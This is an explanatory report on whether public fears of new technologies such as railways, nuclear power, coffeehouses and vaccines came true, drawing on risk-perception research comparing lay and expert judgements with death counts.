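# Public fears of new technologies and the harms that followed

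## What counts as a public fear, and when has one come true?

Public fear of new technology is ordinary people's worry about a machine, substance or technique that is entering their lives. Railways, nuclear reactors, computers and vaccines have all caused it, and artificial intelligence does now. Some of the feared dangers later killed people, while others never arrived, and some very harmful technologies spread with hardly any public worry. Psychologists, sociologists and historians have studied the subject since at least the 1970s, partly because governments keep having to decide whether public alarm is a reason to act.

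Arguments about whether public fears of new technologies come true tend to rely on anecdotes, such as a scare that proved unfounded or the harm done by tobacco. A better assessment requires clearly defined terms. In this report, "the lay public" means people with no special training in a technology or its hazards. "Realized harm" means damage that a technology is known to have done, rather than damage that was only predicted or imagined.

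### Whose fear?

Histories of technology scares often conflate worry among the lay public, warnings by scientists or doctors, campaigns by advocates or rulers, and press coverage. Only the lay public's worry is public fear in the strict sense. It shows in polls, votes, boycotts and protests, though this evidence needs careful interpretation. The social psychologist Martin Bauer notes in *Resistance to new technology* (1995) that a person who does not buy a device may be boycotting it or may never have had the chance to buy one.

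Experts can warn about a technology years before the public worries about it. In the mid-1970s American geneticists suspended some of their own experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the dangers. According to Bauer, the meeting had little effect on the European public, and German press coverage of biotechnology did not peak until 1989. Nuclear power drew mass protest from the 1960s onward, while worry about computers stayed mostly among intellectuals, with some local disputes in certain industries.

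A medical warning about the bicycle is now treated as a popular panic. *There's More to Technophobia Than the Fear of Technology* (Walter, 2020) recounts that physicians in the 1890s cautioned women against "bicycle face", a weary look with dark shadows under the eyes. What some doctors wrote is poor evidence of how many women were afraid to ride, and the bicycle was becoming more popular at the time.

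Press coverage can misrepresent what the public feared, but it is tempting to rely on because old newspapers survive and old opinions mostly don't. A moral panic is an episode of sudden, exaggerated alarm about a group or kind of conduct. In *On the concept of moral panic*, the sociologist David Garland (2008) says he thinks the mass media usually start such episodes and profit most from them. In February 2007, British newspapers and politicians agonized over a run of fatal shootings in London while police figures showed gun crime falling. Outsiders can also manipulate the press. Record producers on the acid house scene did their best to provoke a scare about ecstasy at raves because it would bring them free publicity.

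### A table with too few cells

If there is decent evidence about which technologies the lay public feared, the simplest way to score the public's record is to ask whether people feared each technology and whether it did serious harm. The numbers below are invented, for a world with 100 new technologies.

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **The public feared it** | Borne-out fear: 12 | False alarm: 24 |
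| **The public did not fear it** | Missed harm: 8 | Neither fear nor harm: 56 |

Of the 100 technologies, 20 did serious harm. The base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, is therefore 20 per cent. The 100 technologies are the reference class, the past cases chosen for comparison with a new one.

In this invented world, public fear was evidence of harm, even though the top row shows two false alarms for every fear that came true. People feared 12 of the 20 harmful technologies (60 per cent) and 24 of the 80 harmless ones (30 per cent). Fear was therefore twice as common when the danger was real, which gives a likelihood ratio of two. Learning that the public fears a technology raises the chance of serious harm from 20 per cent to 33 per cent (12 in 36), while learning that the public does not fear it lowers the chance to about 12 per cent (8 in 64). If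 the likelihood ratio were one, knowing whether the public feared a technology would not change the estimated chance of harm.

The choice of reference class can matter more than the ratio. If half the technologies in a class turn out harmful and the ratio stays at two, fear raises the chance of harm from 50 to 67 per cent. Two people can agree about how well the public detects danger and still disagree about a new technology, because one compares it with kitchen appliances and the other with industrial chemicals.

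Real cases don't always fit the four cells. A fear is misdirected if the technology did serious harm, but not the harm people predicted. It belongs on the left of the table if the question is whether the technology was dangerous, and on the right if the question is whether the public's prediction came true. If 4 of the 12 borne-out fears above were misdirected, moving them to the right would lower the share of fears that came true from 33 to 22 per cent. A prevented harm is a real danger that did little damage because people acted on the warning, so counting damage doesn't distinguish it from a false alarm.

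Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, also found that they had too few categories when they reviewed alleged cases of needless regulation for the European Environment Agency. They added separate headings for risks on which "the jury is still out", alarms that never led to regulation, activities that were dangerous in a different way from the one under discussion, and cases where removing one risk introduced another. They count a case as a false positive only if regulators acted against a suspected risk and later science showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more, on the scale they borrow from climate science) that the activity did not pose it.

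That test concerns governments and need not involve the lay public. Regulators took no action against the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine over its alleged link to autism, so Hansen and Tickner leave the case out of their false positives. As a public fear, though, it was a large false alarm, because a great many parents worried and the vaccine did not cause autism.

### What a verdict has to settle

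Judging whether a fear came true requires knowing who was afraid, what harm they expected, how large they expected it to be, and by when. It also requires deciding whether to count the technology's benefits as well as its damage.

Whether a fear came true can depend entirely on how much harm people feared. Acid rain, which critics of environmental regulation have listed among the false alarms, is an example. According to Hansen and Tickner, the American government's research programme on acid rain reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid deposition had harmed sensitive ones, especially the high-altitude spruce and fir of the eastern United States. Someone who feared for the mountaintop spruce was therefore right, while someone who expected forests to die across the whole country was mostly wrong, at least by that date.

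Both the harm from a technology and the public's fear of it can take years to emerge. Many chronic diseases take decades to appear, so a technology can look safe long before there is enough evidence to say that it is. Bauer estimates that in Europe, public controversy began about 20 years after the first nuclear innovations, 12 to 15 years after those in information technology and 8 to 10 years after those in biotechnology. A historian who checks for public worry only in a technology's first few years may find none and record the harm as one the public missed, even though the worry came later.

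Whether a technology's benefits outweigh its harms is partly a question of values. A technology can do all the damage people feared and still be worth having. Whether their fear was mistaken then depends on what they predicted. They could be right that it would kill people but wrong that we would be better off without it.

### The coffeehouses of the 1670s

Writers now often cite the fear of English coffeehouses as an example of a silly fear, sometimes to suggest that fears about AI are silly too. Coffeehouses were not machines, but they were new. Cowan (2004), in *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered*, dates the first one in Britain to 1650, in Oxford, and the first in London to 1652. Customers came for the news as much as the coffee, and Charles II, who took the throne in 1660 after eleven years of republican rule, distrusted coffeehouses from the start. He discussed a ban in 1666,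 but William Coventry talked him out of it, arguing that coffee brought in excise duty, that a ban would stir up resentment, and that the king's own friends spoke more freely in coffeehouses than anywhere else.

Nine years later, on 29 December 1675, Charles II went ahead with *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, which ordered every coffeehouse in England and Wales to close from 10 January. The two main harms he named were that tradesmen wasted working hours there and that "disaffected persons" met there to invent and spread false reports that defamed the government and disturbed the peace.

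The ban never took effect. Coffeehouse-keepers petitioned the king on 6 January, citing their stocks of coffee, their leases and their servants. The king's legal advisers could not agree on whether he had the power to cancel licences that magistrates had granted under an act of parliament. On 8 January he announced a six-month reprieve, which he later extended. His council considered suppressing coffeehouses again in December 1679 and again backed down. The king's brother, James II, was still issuing proclamations against coffeehouse news in October 1688, shortly before he lost the throne.

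This was hardly a lay fear. The king and some of his councillors were afraid of the coffeehouses, while the public drank coffee in them. One observer described London as mutinous over the ban. Ralph Verney, whose letters Cowan quotes, predicted that people would go on meeting and drink sage or rosemary instead, which carried no duty.

The nearest thing to a popular complaint is the *Women's Petition Against Coffee* of 1674. According to Marshall (2016) in *London Coffe Houses*, it accused coffee of making men as "unfruitful" as the deserts the drink came from. The petition is probably not good evidence of what English wives thought, judging by the title of Smithsonian magazine's *This 17th-Century "Women's Petition Against Coffee" Probably Wasn't About Women, or Coffee*. If anyone sincerely feared that coffee would leave the country childless, that fear did not come true.

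So the coffeehouses don't belong in a tally of public fears. They are still a useful example, because whether the king's fear came true depends on how we describe the harm he feared.

The historian Markman Ellis explains that the court used the phrase "false news" for any news that had not come from the court, even when it was true. London's coffeehouses spread such news every day, so if "false news" was the harm the king feared, he was right almost by definition. Finding out whether the reports were actually untrue would require checking the gossip of 1675.

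If the feared harm was organized opposition, there is also a decent case that the king was right. Late in 1675 a pamphlet appeared in the coffeehouses that historians have called the manifesto of the Whigs, the party that would try to keep the king's Catholic brother from succeeding him. The House of Lords ordered it burned, and booksellers more than doubled the price. State business also suffered. In October 1676 word of a planned naval expedition against the pirates of Algiers leaked to the coffeehouses, and the leak wrecked the plan.

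If the feared harm was the overthrow of the king, whether the fear came true depends on how much time we allow and whether coffeehouse talk caused the overthrow. Charles died on the throne in 1685. James fled in 1688, and coffeehouse talk may well have helped turn people against him. But a Dutch army had also landed, and the episodes Cowan documents don't show that the talk was decisive. Showing that the fear of revolution came true would require evidence that is hard to find.

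The king offered no measure of idleness. Londoners spent some of their time in coffeehouses on local government, since at least one parish vestry and one city ward were meeting there by 1674.

Decades later, the royalist Roger North was still complaining that coffeehouses taught sedition, treason and atheism. Whig historians down to Macaulay in the nineteenth century praised the same conversations as a gain for English liberty. The two sides largely agree about what went on in the coffeehouses but disagree about whether open criticism of a king counts as damage.

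The failure of the ban doesn't settle any of this. Cowan attributes the coffeehouses' survival to their licences and the keepers' skill in presenting themselves as respectable tradesmen. The keepers did not argue for free political speech, and they did not have to prove that their customers were harmless.

### Fear as a disorder

Calling the fear an illness avoids all these questions. Bauer (1995) collects examples in *Technophobia*. Nineteenth-century writers used the term "siderodromophobia" for fever after a railway journey and mental agitation at the sight of a passing locomotive. Some participants in the American nuclear debate spoke of "nuclear phobia". "Cyberphobia", the fear of computers, followed in the 1980s, and Bauer counted 298 articles and dissertations on it from 1980 to 1992.

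Bauer thinks the cyberphobia diagnosis was bad psychology. Diagnosing a phobia normally requires observing people's behaviour and measuring their bodily reactions, but proponents of cyberphobia relied on questionnaires alone. They set the threshold for computerphobia in California, and when they used the same questionnaire abroad, 60 per cent of Japanese students and 100 per cent of Indonesian students met it. By comparison, a survey from the period found that the most common phobias affected at most 8 per cent of people in a given year. The researchers admitted to difficulties with translation, but a test that classes every student in a country's sample as phobic is surely flawed.

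He also objects that being unusual is not the same as being sick, and that what counts as unusual depends on where and when a person lives. His other objection is that the diagnosis locates the whole problem in the user, when the machine may have a bad design that somebody could fix.

In place of the medical picture, Bauer compares resistance to acute pain, a signal that something is going wrong and needs attention. He tried this idea on a software project at a large Swiss bank between 1983 and 1991. In 25 interviews, managers of local banks made 510 criticisms of the new system. Those who resisted it made an average of 12.9 complaints about data entry, compared with 8.8 from those who accepted it. By 1991 the designers had solved about 40 per cent of the problems users raised.

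The study covers one project in one bank, and some of the changes came from a quarrel among the designers. The bank managers were also judging software meant for their own branches, which is much easier than guessing what a reactor or a pesticide will do over thirty years. The study supports the claim that resistance can carry useful information, but it can't show that public fears of large technologies usually do.

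Bauer's objection to the label "phobia" is stronger than his pain analogy, and it applies whatever one thinks of the bank. The textbook definition he quotes says a phobia is an extreme fear of something that the sufferer can recognize as harmless. Anyone who calls a fear of technology a phobia therefore assumes that the technology is harmless, which is usually what is in dispute. "Moral panic" has the same defect, since the standard definition includes a reaction out of proportion to the threat. Garland, who defends the concept, admits that people argue over the extent of a problem, sometimes without ever settling it.

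## Why do some technologies frighten people more than others?

A group of American psychologists developed the psychometric paradigm in the 1970s in reply to an engineer. The method let them study fear of technology without first deciding whether the fear was justified. They asked people to rate many hazards on numerical scales, then looked for traits that the frightening ones shared.

### Starr's accident statistics

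In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk society accepts for a given benefit. He assumed that people had already found an acceptable balance by trial and error, so accident records would reveal their preferences. He plotted risk of death against benefit for several activities and concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk when they choose it, as in skiing, than when they don't, as with food preservatives. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable.

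Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got different results. Starr's line for involuntary risks had only four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and he had placed natural hazards arbitrarily. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. The two lines crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them, of 1,000 or any other value. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

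Otway and Cohen's more basic objection was that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but people accept or refuse it based on how dangerous they think it is. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, adds that Starr's categories were odd because they treated taking a car ferry as involuntary. He calls Starr's article a "good bad" paper because its obvious faults provoked others to do better.

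### Thirty hazards and nine scales

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people about 30 activities and technologies, including power mowers, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, in Oregon, and some members' husbands.

Some participants judged the risk of dying from each item. They put the 30 in order, gave the least risky a 10, and scored the others against it, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. Other participants judged the benefits to society in the same way. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, and rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

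- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well scientists know it
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The nine scales overlapped a good deal. Activities that people rated as involuntary, for instance, also tended to be rated hard to control. Factor analysis is a statistical method for summarizing such overlap. Suppose pupils sit six exams, and those who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and physics, while those who do well in French also do well in history and literature. Two scores per pupil would then preserve most of the information in the six marks. The calculation produces the two scores,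 or factors, but a person has to name them by looking at which exams go with each.

A scale's loading measures how strongly it is linked to a factor, from −1 to 1. Squaring the loading gives the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for, and averaging the squares over all nine scales gives the factor's share of the total variation. In the 1978 data, one factor accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and another for 21 per cent. Researchers now call the first unknown risk (new, delayed, unobservable, poorly understood) and the second dread risk (catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable, involuntary).

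The original 1978 results don't fit those labels neatly. Involuntary and uncontrollable hazards were associated with unknown risk, and the scale that measured dread itself loaded almost equally on unknown risk (0.67) and dread risk (0.60). The familiar grouping comes from later studies.

### The same questions in 2013

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with the same list and nearly the same wording. In August 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $3 each for a task that took about 90 minutes. They dropped eight people who clearly weren't reading the instructions. Of the remaining 75, only 33 rated risk, and the other 42 rated benefit.

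Handguns had the highest mean risk rating, at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64. Vaccinations were near the bottom, at 20. The order had changed little in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

The balance between the factors did change, with dread risk now accounting for 37 per cent of the variation in the nine scales and unknown risk for 47 per cent. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that round-the-clock news may have strengthened the dread factor and growing knowledge may have weakened the unknown factor, but they warn that both samples were too small for an exact comparison.

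The table gives the 2013 averages for four technologies. Perceived risk starts at 10, and the other columns run from 1 to 7.

| | Perceived risk | Kills many at once | Dread | Likely to be fatal | Delayed | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| X-rays | 20 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
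| Vaccinations | 20 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Nuclear power ranks far above average on dread risk, while X-rays, vaccinations and cars are all near the average. X-rays and vaccinations are high on unknown risk because people think any harm would appear late and that patients know little about it. Cars are low on unknown risk because everyone knows what a crash is. Nuclear power was extreme on both dimensions in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk.

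Like nuclear power, X-rays expose people to radiation. *Rating the Risks*, an early report from Slovic's group, found that people nevertheless judged X-rays more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreaded than nuclear power. Radiation alone therefore doesn't explain why reactors frighten people.

In the 2013 data, hazards that scored higher on unknown risk got lower risk ratings, although popular summaries of this research often say that people fear what is new and strange. The effect was about as strong as that of dread, which raised risk ratings. Newness did raise perceived risk when Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales separately, but I wouldn't put much weight on that calculation, because the scales overlap and there were only 30 items. It also makes controllable activities look riskier, the opposite of what the dread factor would suggest.

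A high risk rating isn't quite the same as fear. The participants rated handguns the riskiest, but on average they considered the existing level of risk about acceptable. They wanted nuclear power to be roughly two and a half times safer and cars five to eight times safer.

### Where the ratings come from

The factors describe which hazards people rate as risky but don't explain how people form those ratings. They may rely partly on their feelings. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people use their overall liking or disliking of a technology as a shortcut for judging it. If so, they should judge a technology they like to be both safer and more useful, even though safety and usefulness are separate matters.

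Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items. About half had to answer within around five seconds, which left little time to weigh pros and cons. Students who saw more benefit in an item tended to see less risk in it, and this link was stronger under time pressure. The average correlation across items was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. In a second experiment, telling people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology changed their ratings of both.

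Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, asking about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The replication found the same link between perceived risks and benefits, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues note that this doesn't show that feelings cause the link. Someone who learns that a technology is dangerous might infer that it is badly made and therefore less useful.

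The pattern is also absent across the 30 items on the 1978 list, where perceived risk and benefit were more or less unrelated in both 1978 and 2013. That may be because the list includes fire fighting, police work and surgery, which people consider both dangerous and valuable. The affect heuristic probably applies better to technologies people have taken sides on.

Beliefs about how chemicals work are another source of fear. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic used the term "intuitive toxicology" for untrained people's ideas about poisons. Toxicologists start from the dose, since a substance that kills in large amounts may do nothing detectable in tiny ones. Many lay people instead assume that any amount of a harmful chemical is harmful. Someone who thinks this way will be alarmed by a report of pesticide traces in food, however small, and not much reassured by a lower reading.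 But this belief can't fully explain people's fears, even of chemicals, because the 2013 participants rated food colouring and preservatives lowest for risk, at 17 each, and pesticides at 31.

A technology's reputation can also change suddenly after an accident. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and large costs across the industry. Researchers later used the phrase "social amplification of risk" to describe how news coverage, official reactions and conversation can make the response to an event much larger than its direct damage.

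Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, argue that people see some accidents as signs of worse to come. They had 21 women rate ten imaginary accidents. When a bus skids on ice, people learn little about the safety of other buses, but a crash caused by a badly designed steering system in a new car suggests that every car of that model is dangerous. The women's ratings of grief and suffering depended mostly on the number of deaths. The amount the accident revealed about future risk had more influence on how worried they would be and how much they thought society should spend to prevent a recurrence.

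In a follow-up, 78 students rated how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning in each of 30 fields. These ratings correlated 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. So unknown risk, which does little to raise a technology's risk ratings in ordinary times, seems to matter a lot after an accident. But the students were only imagining their reactions, and the experiment left out the journalists and officials who do much to amplify public alarm.

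### How much do the two dimensions explain?

Sjöberg's main complaint is that the psychometric results look strong because researchers average the ratings before analysing them. Averaging removes people's quirks and careless answers, so a simple model fits the averages well. In individual ratings, he says, the model explains about 20 per cent of the variation in perceived risk, rather than the 60 per cent or more its supporters claimed.

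Some of that drop comes from a change of question. Studies that stopped averaging people's ratings usually also switched from explaining why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles to explaining why some people fear nuclear power more than others do. If everybody dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain who fears it most, but it may still explain why people fear it more than bicycles. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) separates the effects of the two changes using a survey in Santiago, Chile, and finds that each reduced the explained variation by a similar amount.

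Other evidence suggests that the model works for individuals, though less well. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997) surveyed 131 residents of Norwich, England, for *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*. The residents disagreed about the risks and traits of the same hazards, but most of the links between traits and perceived risk still held within individuals' answers. Slovic and colleagues reanalysed ratings from 95 lay people, one hazard at a time, and described the support for their own theory as "modest". Dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.20 or higher for 13 of the 30 hazards.

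I think this mostly justifies using the model to compare technologies. The model is much weaker at explaining why your neighbour fears something and you don't.

Sjöberg's point about cause and effect is harder to answer. He thinks dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk. If so, saying that people fear nuclear power because they dread it explains very little. The scales for catastrophe, control and choice are less circular because they describe the hazard. But people may rate a technology as more catastrophic because they already fear it, and a correlation can't rule this out. Sjöberg also argues that the original scales missed an important trait, the sense that a technology tampers with nature, and that dread explains less once this is included. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) he adds that novelty matters little, which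 fits the 2013 ratings better than the popular summary does.

The early samples were small and local, but other researchers have since used the framework in countries including Norway, Hungary and Korea. The close match between the 1978 and 2013 results may partly reflect the participants' politics. About 52 per cent of the 2013 participants were Democrats, compared with 31 per cent of Americans at the time, and Fox-Glassman and Weber assume that the Oregon League also leaned left. Two left-leaning groups might well agree that handguns and nuclear power are especially dangerous.

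*Rating the Risks* compared members of the League of Women Voters and students with the Active Club, a more conservative business and professional group. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the club ranked it eighth. Yet the groups gave similar average ratings on nine scales describing the nature of the risk, so people can agree about what kind of risk a technology poses and still disagree about how big it is.

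The legal scholar Dan Kahan attributes such disagreements to culture. He argues that people tend to believe in or dismiss a danger depending on which fits their group's values. American egalitarians, for example, worry more about gun violence, while individualists worry more about being unable to defend themselves. Kahan's idea builds on a 1982 theory by Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky. Sjöberg considers the evidence for their theory flimsy, but Kahan's version addresses why fears of one technology divide a population, which averaged ratings leave out.

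The other common explanation is trust, since people who trust the companies and officials in charge of a technology may accept assurances that it is safe. Sjöberg finds that such trust typically explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. He cites interviews in two small Swedish communities that had voted against further studies for a nuclear waste site. Some residents did not distrust the industry or the experts but still didn't want the waste. He suspects they doubted whether scientific knowledge was adequate, and reports that doubts about science matter more than distrust of institutions.

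### What the model predicts

The psychometric model predicts that people will be most afraid of a technology that could kill many of them at once and that they can neither avoid nor control. If they also think nobody understands it well, even a small accident should cause alarm far out of proportion to its casualties. A technology that kills people one at a time, in familiar ways, during activities they chose, should cause much less alarm than its death toll would suggest. These predictions are about averages and can be rough. Cars, for example, scored 50 for risk despite a below-average rating for dread, presumably because people know that crashes kill many people.

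The model doesn't measure how much harm a technology will do. Its numbers are all people's opinions, and its two dimensions concern the manner of the harm more than its amount. Ten thousand deaths in one explosion would rate very differently on the dread dimension from ten thousand deaths in separate crashes. Somebody may reasonably care more about the explosion because they judge those deaths to be worse, but the number of dead is the same.

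Some of the traits could still be clues to real danger. A technology that can kill thousands of people at once could have an unusually deadly year. *Rating the Risks* asked people to suppose that the next year would be disastrous for nuclear power, and almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths. Whether that was sensible depends on reactors, weather and how many people live nearby. More surveys of how much people dread reactors wouldn't settle it, and finding out whether dread is evidence of harm requires counting the deaths.

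## How well do lay judgements of risk match the death counts?

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's guesses with official American figures for 41 causes of death. The causes ranged from botulism and fireworks to car accidents and heart disease, so the study tests general knowledge of what kills people more than judgement of new technologies.

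In one experiment, 74 people who had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. The researchers gave each person one true figure to start from. 40 people were told of the roughly 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents, and the other 34 were told of the roughly 1,000 from electrocution. The table shows some results from the group that started from 50,000. The estimates are geometric means, a type of average that a few very high guesses don't raise much.

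| Cause | Average estimate | Actual deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 379 | 2 |
| Tornado | 688 | 90 |
| Flood | 863 | 205 |
| Asthma | 769 | 1,886 |
| Homicide | 8,441 | 18,860 |
| Diabetes | 2,138 | 38,950 |
| All accidents | 86,537 | 112,750 |
| Stroke | 10,668 | 209,100 |
| All cancer | 47,523 | 328,000 |
| Heart disease | 25,900 | 738,000 |
| All disease | 80,779 | 1,740,450 |

People put the causes in roughly the right order. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as an equal step, their average estimates correlated with the actual figures at 0.89 in one group and 0.91 in the other. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because the most common cause on the list killed more than 800,000 times as many people as the rarest. With a range that wide, anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than lightning will get a fairly high correlation.

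People's estimates of death counts were often wrong by a factor of ten or more. They overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, with the switch at about 800 deaths a year in the group that started from 50,000. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Their average estimates for stroke, cancer and heart disease add up to more than their average estimate for all disease.

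Another 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared the causes in pairs. They could usually tell which cause killed more people when the difference was at least twofold, but they did badly on closer pairs and on a few with much larger differences. Stroke killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members picked stroke. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, but only 37 per cent of the students picked lightning.

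Participants in the study by Lichtenstein and colleagues thought murder killed fewer than half as many people as it did, although writers often cite the study to show that people overestimate dramatic deaths such as murder. The researchers counted murder as overestimated because they compared each answer with the general trend in the answers. The estimate for murder was about twice what the trend predicted for a cause that common, while the estimate for diabetes was about a third of what it predicted. In numbers of deaths, participants' largest errors were underestimates of deaths from disease.

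Small changes in the question can also change people's estimates greatly. The group that started from 50,000 gave higher estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people how deadly various illnesses and accidents were in four mathematically equivalent ways. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that people who estimated the death rate for influenza directly put it at 393 per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die, and their answers worked out at 6 per 100,000. The actual rate was 1 per 100,000. The ranking of the maladies stayed much the same whichever question people answered, so the public's ranking of dangers deserves more trust than its estimates of the number of deaths.

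### Do newspapers cause the errors?

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the errors came from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. News outlets report murders and tornadoes but not most deaths from diabetes. If so, a warning might have helped, so they explained the bias to a new group of students and asked them not to let publicity or vivid memories sway them. These students did no better than people who had not been warned.

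In 1979 Barbara Combs and Slovic published a count of the deaths reported in two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, in alternate months over a year. Both papers ran far more articles about accidents than about disease, and about three times as many about homicides as about deaths from all diseases combined. The homicide articles were also more than twice as long.

The number of deaths a newspaper reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates. Some of that link could exist because common causes of death tend to get more coverage and higher estimates. Combs and Slovic therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely coverage and estimates are related among causes that are equally common. These were higher, at 0.89 and 0.85 for the two newspapers.

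That still doesn't show that newspapers mislead their readers. Editors may print what readers already care about, and Slovic and colleagues note that journalism research has found examples of influence in both directions. Editors and readers may also find the same deaths gripping, in which case people would make the same mistakes even if they never read a newspaper.

Later evidence weakens the case for the newspaper explanation. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with a German and a Swiss study that had used the same causes of death. Dramatic deaths got more than their share of media attention in all three studies, but only the 1978 participants overestimated them compared with undramatic deaths. Across the three studies, Pachur found moderate evidence that people had no such bias. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the News* also reports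 disproportionate coverage of dramatic deaths in several major American publications from 1999 to 2020.

People's estimates did follow the number of deaths they could recall among people they knew. This is still a form of availability, but it relies on a better sample, since most people's acquaintances die of ordinary things. The German and Swiss studies had only 45 and 85 participants. Pachur also compared rankings, which can't show whether people underestimate common causes of death in general. So this criticism doesn't refute the finding that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, but the claim that the news makes people exaggerate dramatic deaths has much less support than its fame suggests. But knowing how acquaintances died is little help in judging a technology that hasn't killed anybody yet, so news coverage may matter more there.

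### Experts and the public on 25 hazards

People can get death counts wrong and still have a sensible idea of which technologies are dangerous. *Rating the Risks* tested this on the 30 activities and technologies that Slovic's group used for its other surveys. The researchers found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of them and compared these with the risk ratings from experts and three lay groups.

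| Group | Correlation between rated risk and yearly deaths |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 |
| Active Club | 0.56 |
| Students | 0.50 |

Squaring these figures shows that yearly deaths account for about 85 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings but only 25 to 38 per cent in the lay groups' ratings. The experts rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did, and nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky.

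Some of the death tolls used to compare experts with the public were expert estimates. Officials could count deaths from handguns and plane crashes, but the tolls for nuclear and fossil-fuel power came from calculations about processes that scientists only partly understood. An expert who believed those calculations would match them closely whether or not they were right, so a close match with them doesn't show that experts knew the facts better than the public did. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright challenged this whole line of research, arguing that there was little good evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than lay people do.

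Estimates of the deaths from a nuclear disaster varied widely depending on who made them. The researchers asked people how many deaths they expected from nuclear power in an average year and how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous one, then multiplied the two answers. By this method, almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a large American government assessment published in 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths. It put the odds against such an accident in the following year at about two million to one, assuming 100 working reactors.

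The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Respondents had to suppose that a disaster would happen, so their answers don't show how likely they thought it was. The figure of 3,300 also covered only prompt deaths, while some respondents may have been thinking of cancers that would appear years later. Still, opponents of nuclear power did disagree with the engineers about the facts. In other surveys from the period, they thought a serious accident was likely within their lifetimes and could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

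### When experts were too sure

A 1978 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined the Reactor Safety Study's error bands, the ranges within which the true figures were supposed to lie. The reviewers were "certain that the error bands are understated", partly because of inadequate data and poor statistics, but could not say by how much. The true risk could therefore have been well above or well below the published figure, so the review doesn't show that people who expected 100,000 deaths were right.

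People can underestimate the risk of an accident by assuming that safety systems fail independently. If a plant has five emergency cooling systems and each fails one time in a hundred, the chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion, provided that nothing can disable them all at once. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

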